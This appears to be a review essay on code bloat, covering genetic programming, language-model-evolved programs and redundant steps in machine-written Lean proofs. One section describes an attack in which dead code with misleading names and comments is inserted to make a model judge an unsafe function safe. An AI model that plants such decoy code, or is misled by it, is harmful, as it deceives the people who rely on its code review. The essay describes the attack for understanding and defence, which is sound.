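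Protection and removal bias both depend on inviable code. Luke (2000) tested whether such code causes growth in *Code Growth is Not Caused by Introns*, using a system that marked the inviable regions of each tree so that crossover could not cut inside them. These regions could then neither absorb a harmful swap nor gain material through a harmless one. The amount of inviable code fell considerably, but the trees grew even more than before.

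The extra growth consisted of unoptimised code such as `x + x - x`, which gives little protection because almost any change to it alters the output. Luke concluded that trees grow for some reason other than introns, and that introns appear because large trees have more room for inviable code.

Luke (2003), in *Modification Point Depth and Genome Growth in Genetic Programming*, proposed another possible reason that programs grow. A change near the top of a tree affects most of the calculation, while one far down usually affects little, so the children that survive tend to come from deep cuts. Large trees have more deep nodes and therefore leave more surviving children, and a deep cut also removes only a small branch. Like removal bias, this explanation depends on the removed branches being small, but it doesn't require any part of the tree to be idle.

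Luke's result seems to me hard to reconcile with any theory in which inviable code makes trees grow. It is weaker evidence against the broader idea that programs grow because large ones are harder to break.

### More long programs than short ones

William Langdon and Riccardo Poli explained program growth without relying on introns or crossover. Any program can be rewritten at greater length, but it can be shortened only to some minimum. The number of possible programs also rises steeply with size. Trees whose operations all take two arguments have 2 possible shapes at five nodes and 16,796 at 21 nodes, not counting the choice of operations and variables. Banzhaf and Bakurov summarise Langdon and Poli's further finding that, beyond a certain length, the share of programs with any given fitness hardly changes. The number of programs at each fitness level therefore grows roughly as fast as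 the total.

Once a search stops finding improvements, selection mostly preserves programs that are as good as the current best. The search then wanders among ways of writing the same solution, and since most of those are long, it drifts towards longer programs. *The Evolution of Size and Shape* tested the protection theory in several experiments, found it incomplete, and concluded that this kind of bloat should occur in any search over variable-length programs unless something counteracts it.

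*Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums* (2025) removed the most obvious alternative cause of program growth, a bias toward adding instructions. The experiment used *linear genetic programming*, in which a program is a list of instructions instead of a tree. Variation added an instruction half the time and removed one half the time, but the programs still grew.

Langdon also tested a prediction about how fast programs grow, which few of the other theories offer. Program size should eventually grow with the square of the number of generations. Runs of up to fifty generations had shown slower growth, with exponents between 1.2 and 1.5. In *Quadratic Bloat in Genetic Programming*, Langdon extended the runs to 600 generations on two simple problems. Growth reached the quadratic limit in the problem with continuous fitness. It stayed below that limit in the problem with discrete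 scores, because nearly all the programs came to behave alike. In programs of about a million nodes, crossover had almost stopped doing damage, much as the odds of it landing in padding would suggest.

### Crossover bias

Stephen Dignum and Poli looked at the spread of program sizes instead of the average. If two 11-node trees swap a nine-node branch for a single leaf, the children have 3 and 19 nodes, but the average is still 11. *An Overview of Schema Theory* (2014) explains that repeated crossover pushes a population towards a distribution in which small programs are much more common than large ones.

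Very small programs can rarely solve anything, so selection removes them and average program size rises. Crossover then produces more small programs, and selection removes those too. In the size equation, the covariance comes from the poor fitness of the smallest programs, and the largest need not be fitter than medium-sized ones.

The theory led to the surprising result that limiting program size, a standard remedy for bloat, can speed up growth early in a run, because the limit leads to more small programs, which selection then discards. Populations also bloat more readily when their initial program sizes follow the distribution that crossover tends to produce than when they are built in the usual way. But crossover bias cannot fully explain bloat, since the linear programs described above grew even though variation added and removed instructions equally often.

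### What remains disputed

Most of these mechanisms can operate together, and how much each contributes is an open question. The answer may depend on how the programs are stored. In linear genetic programming, a typical intron is an instruction that stores a value no later instruction uses, like the `per_km` line in the taxi program. Such code is safe to change, so the protection theory fits it better than it fits trees full of unoptimised code.

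Even there, protection may not be what first produces introns. *Code Growth and Neutral Variations* (2007) found that, with very small mutations, nearly all introns in linear programs arose through *neutral variations*, changes that left fitness the same. Introns do make later changes more likely to be neutral, but this evidence suggests that the neutral changes come first and the introns accumulate from them.

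Banzhaf and Bakurov expected program trees to bloat more when crossover produced most of the children, but the trees grew larger when mutation produced most of them. They suggest that mutation was more destructive than crossover and that bloat was a protective response. That is possible, but the new branches that mutation inserts may also have been larger than the ones they replaced. An experiment that matched the sizes of the removed and inserted branches would help separate the two explanations.

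### Limits and penalties

The simplest remedy is to limit the depth or size of a tree. If a child exceeds the limit, one of its parents takes its place. A fixed limit has no effect until programs reach it, and it may rule out the solution if the problem is harder than expected. Silva's *dynamic limits* start low and rise when a larger program is the best so far. On four test problems, including one in which a simulated ant had to follow a food trail, dynamic limits matched some of the best existing methods without adding settings for the user to choose.

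*Parsimony pressure* makes size part of the score:

adjusted fitness = fitness − c × size.

According to the size equation, growth stops when the covariance between size and adjusted fitness is zero, which happens at c = Cov(size, fitness) / Var(size), where Var(size) is the variance of the sizes. Suppose programs of 10, 20 and 30 nodes have fitnesses of 2, 4 and 3. Without a penalty, the expected growth is 1.1 nodes. The formula gives c = 0.05, which changes the fitnesses to 1.5, 3 and 1.5. The expected size of a parent is then 20, the current average, and the fittest program is still the most likely to be selected. With c = 0.1, the fitnesses become 1, 2 and 0, and the expected size falls to 16.7.

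People often choose c by trial. *SymboLLM-FE* (2026), a system that combines symbolic regression with a language model, tried six values from 0.005 to 0.05 and kept the one with the smallest error on a validation set. Besides tidiness, such penalties have a statistical justification. *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (2026) treats bloat as an expansion of the set of formulas the search chooses from, which increases the risk of finding one that fits the training data by luck.

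A gentler method, *lexicographic parsimony pressure*, prefers the smaller program only when two are equally fit. It can still block an improvement that requires several additions, none of which helps until all are present, because it removes each addition as it appears. In *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover*, Kötzing, Lagodzinski and colleagues (2018) studied three artificial problems with large plateaus, regions where many programs have the same fitness. They proved that a simple local search could not solve all three efficiently, with or without the preference for small programs. Adding a crossover that joins two programs made all three efficiently solvable, even with the preference in place.

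### Does inactive code help the search?

If idle code can become useful later, removing it can hurt performance. *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming* mentions an earlier finding that genetic programming performed significantly worse when all introns were pruned in every generation. Introns added on purpose have generally helped in linear programs and usually hurt in trees. Harries and Smith (1998) also investigated such introns in *Code Growth, Explicitly Defined Introns and Alternative Selection Schemes*.

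The most developed case for idle code comes from *Cartesian genetic programming*, which Julian Miller and colleagues devised. A program here is a list of nodes whose length never changes, and each node names an operation and the inputs or earlier nodes it uses:

```
node 1:  x * x
node 2:  x + 7
node 3:  node 1 + x
node 4:  node 2 * node 3
output:  node 3
```

Nodes 2 and 4 are idle because the output does not depend on them. But a mutation that changes the output from node 3 to node 4 would bring both into use at once. *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2025) notes that the list's fixed length limits bloat.

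The usual search keeps one parent and makes four mutated children, and a child replaces the parent if it is at least as fit. Because a tie is enough, idle nodes can change freely over generations, which is called *neutral drift*. Suppose an improvement needs two particular changes, each of which occurs in one child in a thousand. The chance of both occurring in the same child is one in a million. But if the first occurs in an idle node and remains there, each later child that inherits it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of gaining the second. Further mutations may undo the first change before the second occurs, which limits this advantage.

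Drift also wastes tests. If 95% of a program's settings are idle and a mutation changes one at random, 95% of children behave exactly like their parent, so testing them reveals nothing new. In 2002 Tina Yu and Miller reported that neutral drift helped on a parity problem, which asks whether the number of ones in a string of bits is even. With the operations they allowed, nearly every wrong formula gets half the cases right, so fitness gives the search almost no guidance. Michael Collins replied in 2005 that correct formulas are fairly common in that space, and that sampling random formulas without introns found them considerably more efficiently. His result undermines parity as evidence for drift, but a problem where fitness offers so little guidance is also a poor test of whether drift helps a search that can improve step by step.

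## Unneeded code in programs that language models write and evolve

Crossover in genetic programming cuts programs at random places, regardless of what the code there does. A language model reads a program before editing it, so it could identify a line that does nothing and delete it, but it often leaves the line in.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Meta-SR*, published several programs that show this. Their system has a language model write selection operators, the part of a genetic programming system that picks parents, by combining and revising earlier operators. One result has roughly this structure:

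```python
def choose_parents(population, k):
    n = len(population)              # no later line uses n
    first = []
    while len(first) < k // 2:
        first.append(best_on_random_rows(population))
    if not first:                    # never true if k is 2 or more
        first = random_choice(population, k // 2)
    return pair_up(first, population)
```

The line that sets `n` is *dead code*, meaning code that never runs or whose result is never used. The fallback under `if not first` is there in case the loop finds no parents, but the loop's first pass always finds one. If the caller asks for fewer than two parents, the loop doesn't run, and the fallback picks none either.

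The model wrote this operator by combining two parent operators. Both parents contained the fallback and computed `n`, but only one used `n`. The line that computes `n` is therefore either a vestige of the parent that needed it or a by-product copied from the parent that didn't, and the child's code does not show which.

### Why the extra lines appear and stay

The model seems to have learned to write the fallback from its training data. Programmers often check for empty lists and missing files because they don't know who will call their code. A model trained on such code will tend to write the same checks, even where the surrounding lines make them pointless. To test this conjecture properly, researchers could train two models on the same code, one with the checks and one without, and compare what they write.

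Some of these checks are dormant. The best operator in Zhang and colleagues' main experiment scores formulas on small slices of the data and gives every formula an infinite error if a slice is empty. This check never took effect during the search, because even the smallest dataset left 192 rows for fitting, enough to fill all 25 consecutive slices of seven rows. With 100 rows, ten slices are empty, so all formulas tie at infinite error and the operator picks the smallest one, however bad its predictions are. Zhang and colleagues found the fault by reading the code, and a version that skipped empty slices did better on small datasets.

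Repeated editing may also add more code than it removes. A cautious editor prefers adding code because deleting a line can break a working program, while adding a separate branch usually leaves the old behaviour intact. Researchers have compared the lengths of programs before and after a model's edits, but a longer program does not necessarily contain more idle code.

Finally, tests rarely penalise extra lines, so neither training on test results nor selection by test score directly rewards removing them. This explanation has the best experimental support, because Zhang and colleagues ran their search with and without pressure on length.

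### Search in which a model proposes the changes

An *evolutionary coding agent* starts with a task description, a first program and an evaluator, which runs and scores each candidate program. At each step, the system picks a stored program as the parent and puts its code and score into a prompt, often alongside other good programs. The language model returns either a complete new program or replacements for particular lines. The evaluator scores the result, and the system stores it. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, established the method, and several open-source systems now use it.

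Crossover only moves code between programs, but a model's edit can lengthen a program directly. This adds a term to the size equation for genetic programming:

expected change in mean size = Cov(size, fitness) / mean fitness + average number of lines an edit adds,

where the last average is taken over the selected parents. Suppose the programs average 100 lines, length has nothing to do with fitness, and each edit adds five lines. After 20 generations the average is 200 lines, although selection never favoured a long program. Growth in these systems can therefore come from the model's way of writing as well as from selection.

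### Lines that come back in EvoTrace

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoTrace, a dataset of 121 runs of such searches. The runs used four systems and five language models on 16 tasks. Six tasks were mathematical, such as packing circles into a square, and ten came from programming contests in which entrants look for good approximate solutions. Each run had 100 steps, and the runs together produced 10,672 different programs.

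Pelleriti and colleagues checked whether each added line had been deleted earlier in the same lineage. In the median run, about 30% of added lines were ones deleted earlier, typically five steps before. This share rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Some rise is expected even if the model's habits stay the same, because the list of deleted lines that a new line can match keeps growing.

One example comes from a program that places points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. It uses *simulated annealing*, a random search that accepts fewer bad moves as it "cools". An edit changed the cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988. The old line was back within five steps, and later edits deleted and restored it again.

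Pelleriti and colleagues describe the returning lines as byte-for-byte identical to the deleted ones. Their appendix defines the rate more loosely, also counting lines that differ only in a number and changes to comments or spacing. On one contest task, number-only changes made up 20% of the changed lines of code when a model returned line replacements, but 2% when it rewrote the whole program.

A line that returns during evolution may still affect what the program does. The cooling rate, for example, controls how the program searches, whatever its value. The 30% therefore measures how often the evolutionary search repeats itself, not the share of useless code in the finished programs.

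The repetition may come from the models themselves. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) started with a small program that steered a simulated agent around a grid. They had a model alter it 300 times in a row and kept every valid result, without scoring or selecting among them. Across 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs, 71% of these chains of changes visited fewer than 100 different programs, while random mutation from the same starting points visited about 270. Many of the models' changes only swapped one action or direction for another inside a structure that the chain had already visited.

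The effect varied a lot with the prompt and the model. Asking for "exploratory modifications" produced an average of 269 different programs, compared with 52 for "minor but meaningful modifications", and models that reasoned before answering repeated themselves less. A preference for familiar forms could explain why deleted lines return in EvoTrace, but Gurkan and colleagues used a tiny artificial language and did not test the connection. The repetition in the annealing example could also occur because sensible cooling rates lie in a narrow range, where a model that keeps adjusting the rate will eventually reuse an old value.

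### How much the EvoTrace programs grew

In the median mathematics run, the best program was 1.33 times as long as the starting program and had 1.70 times as many numerical settings. Program length hardly changed on the contest tasks, but those runs started from long programs, so the same number of new lines would have made a smaller proportional difference.

A run of 100 steps also gives programs less opportunity to grow than it seems to, because most steps produced programs that were not ancestors of the final one. Only about six edits separated the best mathematics program from the starting one, and about four on the contest tasks. Growth of 1.33 times over six edits is about 5% per edit, which is not negligible. A search with longer lines of descent might show much more bloat.

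It is unknown whether the added third does anything. Pelleriti and colleagues say their software supports experiments that remove program components, but they report no results from such experiments. Their closest example is an edit that deleted a program's entire final phase and raised the program's score by 0.067. The edit also changed several numerical settings, so the deleted phase may have lowered the score, had no effect, or even raised it slightly.

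In another experiment, they took programs from the middle of runs, left the structure alone, and tuned a handful of numbers in each with 24 trial evaluations. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat the best program that the full run found, so the code added by later edits was not necessary to reach that score. That code may still have been active, since a new component can produce the same improvement as better settings.

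They also reran the prompts behind 36 improvements, ten times each. The model almost never wrote the same program again, yet the median rerun reached 76% of the original score. Much of the code in an evolved program, whether needed or not, seems to be one of many versions that would have worked.

### Conflicting evidence on bloat

Zhang and colleagues controlled program length in two ways. The prompt asked for at most 30 lines, which the model usually exceeded. When choosing survivors, the system also penalised a program if a similar one was at least as accurate and at least as short. The table compares searches with and without these controls. The scores measure how well the resulting formulas predicted held-out data, where 1 is perfect. The "advice" is a list in the prompt of properties that a good selection operator should have.

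| Model and prompt | Lines, length controlled | Lines, not controlled | Score, controlled | Score, not controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini, with advice | 43 | 80 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 Mini, with advice | 50 | 124 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, no advice | 41 | 222 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no advice | 36 | 211 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

The figures are medians of three runs, except for the 222, where only one run finished within a day. Without the controls, programs were about two to six times as long and no better, which fits the definition of bloat. But switching off the controls also replaced the whole method of choosing survivors, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of selection. Zhang and colleagues also counted lines without testing which ones mattered, so the extra lines may have been a long-winded way of doing necessary work.

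van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues (2025), in *Code Evolution Graphs*, also found growth. They counted tokens, here meaning the separate names, numbers and symbols in the code, in programs from a system that repeatedly asks a model to improve its best program so far. The count tended to rise over a run, most clearly with GPT-4o.

Not all of this growth was bloat. On general numerical optimisation and packing items into bins as they arrive, more complex programs tended to score better. On the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, simpler programs did better, yet one system's programs kept getting more complex. That case looks most like bloat, although a correlation doesn't show that the added code was idle or harmful.

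In *CODEEVOLVE*, Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) found no consistent evidence of uncontrolled bloat in their own system's programs. They analysed three runs on each of three mathematical tasks. Depending on the task, between 36% and 45% of accepted edits left the program the same length or made it shorter.

But the median child was longer than its parent, by 4 lines on one task and by 15 and 16 on the others. For a typical program of about 180 lines, 15 lines is an 8% increase, which is more growth per edit than the rough figure for EvoTrace. So the studies' results differ less than their summaries suggest.

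On the circle-packing task, the correlation between program length and fitness was −0.09, so long programs had almost no selective advantage, and the best programs were slightly shorter than typical ones. The added lines must therefore have come mainly from the way the model edits. On the other two tasks, longer programs tended to score somewhat better, and the best programs were much longer than typical ones. Assumpção and colleagues suggest adding program length to the features their system uses to keep its stored programs varied.

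Several things could account for the remaining differences. A system has to grow its program if it starts from a few lines, but not if it starts from a long contest program. Most edits in CodeEvolve replaced over 80% of the program, and a complete rewrite lets the model leave out old material. Zhang and colleagues mostly asked the model to combine two programs, which may lead it to keep parts of both. But when they had it combine programs less often and revise single ones more often, the programs written with the advice but without length control came to 101 lines instead of 80. Their results also suggest that models write more with less guidance, since programs without length control were much longer when the model wasn't given the advice.

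It is harder to judge how complete rewrites and starting length affect growth. Pelleriti and colleagues ran the same model with line replacements and with complete rewrites, but they reported the effect on number-only changes, not on growth. In EvoTrace, the contest tasks started from much longer programs than the mathematical ones, so the effect of length cannot be separated from the effect of the task. Running one system on one task with short and long starting programs would be an easy way to test the effect of length. Measuring how much of the growth is idle would still require deleting the added parts and running the evaluator again.

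### Dead and duplicated code in ordinary programming

Most code from language models does not come out of a long evolutionary search. *Unveiling Inefficiencies in LLM-Generated Code* (2025) examines 492 short Python programs written by three small models, CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and CodeGemma, for a standard set of 164 programming tasks. Another model suggested possible faults, and two researchers then read and labelled the programs themselves. Several of their categories concern unneeded code, but few of them are dead code in the strict sense:

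| Finding | Share of programs | Dead code? |
|---|---|---|
| An `else` that could be dropped | 17.5% | No, the code under it can still run |
| The same calculation repeated | 5.3% | No, the program uses the result |
| An `if` block where returning the condition would do | 3.0% | No, the block decides the result |
| Duplicated blocks of code | 2.4% | Sometimes |
| Steps that do not affect the output | 2.4% | Yes |

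An unnecessary `else` is a matter of style. After `if km < 0: return 0`, the taxi function behaves the same whether the rest of its code is under an `else` or continues on the next line. The category closest to dead code covers 12 of the 492 programs, or 2.4%.

That figure is low, but it comes from small models, much weaker than later ones, and from functions short enough to write in one go. A coding agent that works for hours in a large project has more chances to leave unneeded code. It can abandon an approach without deleting all of its code, or write a new function because it didn't find the existing one. The 492 programs don't show how often that happens.

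They also cannot show whether models are worse than people, because the researchers did not label human solutions to the same tasks. *Unveiling Inefficiencies in LLM-Generated Code* summarises earlier comparisons, in which models often passed more tests than human developers and generally wrote code that was about as readable. People still wrote faster code when they optimised it by hand, and models introduced new errors more often when they tried to make code easier to maintain.

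None of those results measures how much dead code the programs contain. A program with no dead code can still get a poor general quality score because it gives wrong answers, runs slowly or has confusing variable names. In the same sample of 492 programs, faulty logic was by far the most common problem, affecting 68.5% of them. To compare dead code fairly, researchers would give people and agents the same tasks, then remove each part of the finished programs in turn and rerun the tests.

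The researchers also surveyed 58 programmers and researchers, most of whom used commercial products such as ChatGPT and Copilot. Respondents rated how often they met each problem on a scale from 1 to 5. Steps that do not affect the output averaged 3.0, duplicated code 2.5 and unnecessary `else` statements 2.3, nearly the reverse of the order in the sample. Commercial tools may produce different kinds of unneeded code, or people may hardly notice an extra `else`. Some respondents found duplication less noticeable with Copilot and Cursor, which suggest code inside the programmer's editor. One respondent complained of needlessly long code for simple tasks, and another of uselessly simplified code for complex ones.

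### Dead code that misleads a reader

Dead code doesn't change what a program computes, but a language model reading the program as text also reads the dead lines. *DCE-LLM* (2025), which describes a tool for finding and removing dead code, cites attacks that exploit this. The attacker inserts code that has no effect on the program, and a model analysing the program then reaches a wrong conclusion.

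In the taxi function, for example, someone could add a block under a condition that is never true, with variable names and comments that suggest a thorough security check. The fares would all stay the same, but a model asked whether the function is safe might be more likely to say yes. Unlike a backdoor, the block needs no trigger, because it influences whoever reads the code and never has to run.

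Something similar could happen by accident in an evolutionary search, because each parent's code becomes part of the prompt for its child. Idle lines make that prompt longer and more expensive even if they never run. Zhang and colleagues found that without length control, their system produced considerably more text and so cost more. Idle lines may also influence what the model writes next. The model might start calling an unused function, much as a mutation can connect an idle node in Cartesian genetic programming, or it might repeat a pointless check because the parent already has several.

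Researchers could test this by removing the idle lines from each parent before the model sees it, then comparing the children with those from an ordinary search. Both versions of a parent would compute the same results, so any systematic difference between their children would have to come from the model reading the idle lines.

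## Unneeded steps in machine-written proofs

A removal test on a program covers only the inputs tried, but the same test on a formal proof covers every case of the theorem, even if the theorem is about all whole numbers. A proof assistant checks each step against a small set of logical rules, so a researcher can delete a step, rerun the checker, and see whether it accepts the remaining proof.

Most AI systems for formal mathematics write proofs in Lean, a proof assistant. They draw on mathlib, a library of over 250,000 theorems that human contributors wrote and reviewed.

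### A claim that nothing uses

This Lean proof extends an example from *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026). It shows that if x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z + 1.

```lean
theorem two_steps (x y z : Nat) (h1 : x ≤ y) (h2 : y ≤ z) :
    x ≤ z + 1 := by
  have h3 : x ≤ z := Nat.le_trans h1 h2
  have h4 : y ≤ z + 1 := Nat.le_succ_of_le h2
  exact Nat.le_succ_of_le h3
```

The first two lines state the theorem and name its assumptions. Each `have` line proves an intermediate claim and names it, and the last line derives the conclusion from `h3`. Nothing uses `h4`, so Lean still accepts the proof without it.

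Deleting `h3` causes an error because the last line refers to it. But the proof doesn't need `h3` as a separate claim, since its short justification could go directly into the last line. The single word `omega`, which calls an automatic procedure for whole-number arithmetic, could also replace the whole argument. Commands such as `have`, `exact` and `omega` are called *tactics*.

Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026) point out in *AXLE* that a Lean file can compile even if it contains `sorry` (a placeholder for a missing proof), adds a new axiom, or proves a weaker theorem than intended. A pruning tool has to rule these cases out. The checker's result also holds only for one version of Lean and its library. For example, `first | simp | omega` tries the tactic `simp` and runs `omega` only if `simp` fails, so `omega` may be unnecessary under this year's version but needed under next year's.

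### Why provers leave such steps

Many provers are language models trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends only on whether Lean accepts the proof. The example earns the same reward with or without `h4`. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski et al., 2025) attributes proofs full of redundant steps to this kind of reward. Its most striking case is Seed-Prover's proof of a 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problem. The proof is 4,357 lines long and has 16 times as many characters as the informal version.

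A model that writes a proof from top to bottom also has to state claims before it is clear which ones the final steps will use. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a large Lean project on statistical learning theory, notes that unused `have` statements pile up during exploratory proof search.

Other redundancy looks more like habit. Several examples in Gu and colleagues restate the theorem as an intermediate claim called `h_main`, prove that, and finish with `exact h_main`. One of them records that k ≤ n − 1, then records it again on the next line under another name.

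### Tools for pruning proofs

Lean's *linters* are automatic checks that flag suspicious code. One flags tactics that leave the proof state unchanged. It would miss `h4`, which changes the state by adding a fact that no later step needs.

AXLE, a cloud service for working with Lean proofs, removes both the tactics that linters flag and the `have` steps whose names never appear again. Removing one step can leave another unused, so AXLE repeats the process until nothing changes. It undoes any pass that causes an error, which can happen because tactics such as `omega` search all the available facts, including ones that the proof never mentions by name.

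In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) test directly whether each step in a proof is needed. Their tool removes a tactic, applies the next one to the goal the removed tactic had acted on, and reruns the rest of the proof. If the proof still works, the tool leaves the tactic out and starts again from the beginning, because removing one step may make another removable. In one training run, the tool simplified 59% of the proofs longer than one tactic.

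The amount a tool can remove varies greatly with the source. Bourigault (2026), in *LeanPolish*, combined deletion with small verified replacements, such as a shorter tactic that proves the same claim. One pass removed these shares of the tokens:

| Source of the proofs | Tokens removed |
|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2, on miniF2F (olympiad and undergraduate problems) | 19.7% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, on PutnamBench (a US university competition) | 6.1% |
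| Seed-Prover 1.5, on Putnam 2025 | 2.6% |
| AxiomProver, on Putnam 2025 | 1.3% |
| Aristotle, on IMO 2025 | 0.3–0.5% |
| mathlib, written by people | 0.27% |

Repeating the passes until nothing changed raised the first figure to 27.5%. The provers solved different problems, so the table is not a fair ranking of them. Some of the published proofs may also have been cleaned up already. The company behind AxiomProver, for instance, also built AXLE.

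### ProofOptimizer

Gu and colleagues trained a model to go further and rewrite proofs. They had no collection of long proofs paired with short ones, so they made their own training data. One model turned informal solutions into outlines with gaps, and each gap became a separate theorem. They discarded the trivial theorems and had Goedel-Prover-V2 prove about 145,000 of the rest.

Their own model, with 7 billion weights, then proposed four shorter versions of each proof. Lean rejected the invalid ones, and they trained the model on the valid versions that were at least 20% shorter. They ran three rounds of this method, called *expert iteration*. They trained a second version of the model with reinforcement learning, using the fraction of length saved as the reward. It did better than the first with a single attempt per proof but worse with 32, because its proposals were less varied.

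In the finished system, a linter first removes tactics that do nothing. The model then proposes many shorter proofs, and a loop feeds the shortest valid one back to the model for another round. After eight rounds, the average reduction per proof was 87% on miniF2F and 57% on PutnamBench. With a larger budget, the system shortened Seed-Prover's four IMO 2025 proofs by 49% on average.

Longer proofs shrank less. The average PutnamBench proof went from 1,468 tokens to 811, so the total length fell by only 45%. For the IMO proofs, the system kept the statement of every lemma and shortened only the proofs beneath them, so it could not remove a lemma that the main result didn't need.

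Shorter proofs usually took less time to check, but some took much longer, because the model had replaced a fast argument with a brief command that tries every case. When Gu and colleagues minimised checking effort instead of length, these slow proofs disappeared and most of the shortening remained.

They also trained two copies of their base model on proofs of the same problems, one on the originals (147 tokens on average) and one on the shortened versions (85 tokens). The copy trained on short proofs did about 2% better on miniF2F. This is a small gain from a preliminary experiment, and it's unclear whether it came from removing idle steps or from using simpler arguments.

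### Deletion or a different proof

Most of ProofOptimizer's reduction probably came from replacing proofs with different ones rather than deleting idle steps. The linter alone removed 9.2% on miniF2F and 7.4% on PutnamBench. The model may have deleted idle steps that the linter missed, such as unused claims, but it also replaced many of the miniF2F proofs with a single call to an automatic tactic, which is a different proof, like replacing the body of `two_steps` with `omega`.

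Bourigault's data separate deletions from replacements, which allows a second estimate. Deletions account for 29% of the tokens saved on miniF2F and 72% on PutnamBench. Multiplying these shares by the reductions in the table gives roughly 6% and 4% of all tokens as deletable in one pass. The two estimates are similar, but the studies disagree about the linter for tactics that do nothing, which Bourigault reports saved at most 0.01%. The studies used different samples of proofs, but it is unclear why the gap is so large.

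Newer systems can shorten proofs much further by finding different ones. *Par for the Proof* (Rao, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to a contest to shorten 60 Lean proofs and reduce the computation needed to check them. An OpenAI model proposed new proofs, and Lean measured each one. Total length fell from 85,453 tokens to 11,356. *A Self-Hosted, Time-Budgeted Agent for Lean Proof Refactoring* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that used an open-weight model and cut length by 62% on average.

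Rao and colleagues also ran a program that makes only local edits, such as deleting steps or shortening individual tactics. Going by their scores on 15 practice problems, the program reduced length and checking effort by about 16% on average, compared with about 89% for the model.

One of the 60 theorems concerns a family of subsets of a finite set in which every two subsets overlap and no further subset can be added without breaking this property. The original proof that the family contains exactly half of all subsets took 1,754 tokens. The model's proof took only 27 because it applied a theorem about such families that was already in mathlib. If every step of the original proof was necessary to its argument, a removal test would find nothing to cut, even though the proof was 65 times as long as it had to be.

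### Aryal's comparison with human proofs

Aryal asked how machine-written proofs differ from human ones, using 96 randomly chosen projects from OpenAI's public library of 524. They contain about 36,000 theorems. Aryal compared them mainly with mathlib and, in a smaller comparison, with two human research efforts that, like OpenAI's projects, aimed at particular results. All the proofs had to compile with the same version of Lean and mathlib.

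Lean translates a proof's tactics into a *proof term*, a tree of elementary steps that its trusted core checks. Aryal measured a proof's size by counting the nodes in this tree, not by the proof's text, then calculated what the size would be if every intermediate claim were removed and its justification copied to each place that used the claim.

Suppose a claim's justification has p nodes and the proof uses the claim u times. Without the claim, those copies take u × p nodes. With it, the proof needs p nodes for one copy, u references to it and one node to introduce it. The claim therefore saves space when

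(u − 1) × p > u + 1.

Stating a claim as a separate step makes a proof smaller if the claim is used twice and its justification has more than three nodes, but never if the claim is used only once, because there is no repeated justification to remove.

The table gives the results for proofs of at least ten steps. The last column is for a sphere-packing proof written by Gauss, an AI system from Math Inc.

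| | mathlib | Human research | OpenAI | Gauss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs with an intermediate claim | 17% | 33% | 47% | 54% |
| Claims never used | 1% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Claims used once | 74% | 77% | 82% | 88% |
| Claims used more than once | 25% | 22% | 16% | 9% |
| Proofs larger with their claims than without | 13% | 26% | 40% | 50% |
| Realised compression | 73% | 61% | 31% | 14% |
| Realised compression, proofs without automation | 86% | 82% | 55% | 33% |

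Only 2% of the claims in OpenAI's proofs are unused like `h4`, so the 40% figure is not a count of idle steps. Most claims are like `h3`, which the proof uses once. Deleting such a claim breaks the proof, but a small rearrangement makes it unnecessary, as with unoptimised code in evolved formulas, such as `x + x - x`. These claims may also make a proof easier to read, which node counts do not measure.

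The effect on size is small. On average, OpenAI's proofs are about 2.5% larger with their claims than without them, while mathlib's are about 1% smaller. Much of the gap between 40% and 13% arises because OpenAI's proofs more often contain claims. Among proofs that contain any claim, about 85% of OpenAI's and about 76% of mathlib's are larger for it.

*Realised compression* measures whether a proof names the pieces it repeats. Aryal removed all the claims, looked for identical pieces in the result, and calculated how much space would be saved by proving each worthwhile piece once and reusing it. The realised share is the part of this saving that the proof's original claims achieve, excluding those that waste space. It is 31% for OpenAI and 73% for mathlib.

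OpenAI's share is low even though its useful claims save more than mathlib's. Aryal measures savings in bits, where saving one bit halves the size. The useful claims save 0.035 bits per proof in OpenAI's library and 0.029 in mathlib. But the available saving is 0.115 bits in OpenAI's proofs and only 0.039 in mathlib's, so OpenAI's proofs leave much more repetition in place.

### Controls and failed first impressions

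When a proof calls `omega`, the tactic writes a long *certificate* into the proof term to justify its answer. Certificates are repetitive, and an author cannot name the pieces inside them. OpenAI's proofs call such automation 21% of the time, and mathlib's 4%. Excluding all proofs that call it narrows the gap in realised compression, but the gap is still considerable, at 55% for OpenAI and 86% for mathlib. Proof length does not explain the gap either, since mathlib realises more compression at every size from 30 nodes up.

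Excess claims hardly depend on automation. A randomly chosen OpenAI project wastes more space on claims than a randomly chosen mathlib project 95% of the time, or 94% of the time when the comparison includes only proofs without automation.

Several apparent differences shrank or disappeared on further checks. OpenAI's proofs are longer than mathlib's, but Aryal attributes most of the difference to automation. Without it, the chance that a random OpenAI project has longer proofs than a random mathlib project falls from 87% to 73%, so some difference remains. OpenAI's proofs also seemed slightly more compressible, but that difference disappeared. A difference in how much projects save by reusing their own lemmas was no longer significant once the sample grew from 67 projects to 94.

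Under a simple statistical model trained on mathlib's proof terms, OpenAI's steps were on average no more surprising than mathlib's. But claims used only once are very predictable, and they had lowered OpenAI's average. Among proofs without wasteful claims, OpenAI's steps were more surprising. OpenAI's mix of steps also differs from mathlib's 5.8 times as much as random samples of mathlib differ from the rest of the library. Correcting for automation lowers this ratio to between 3.4 and 3.9, but Aryal did not control this comparison for subject matter.

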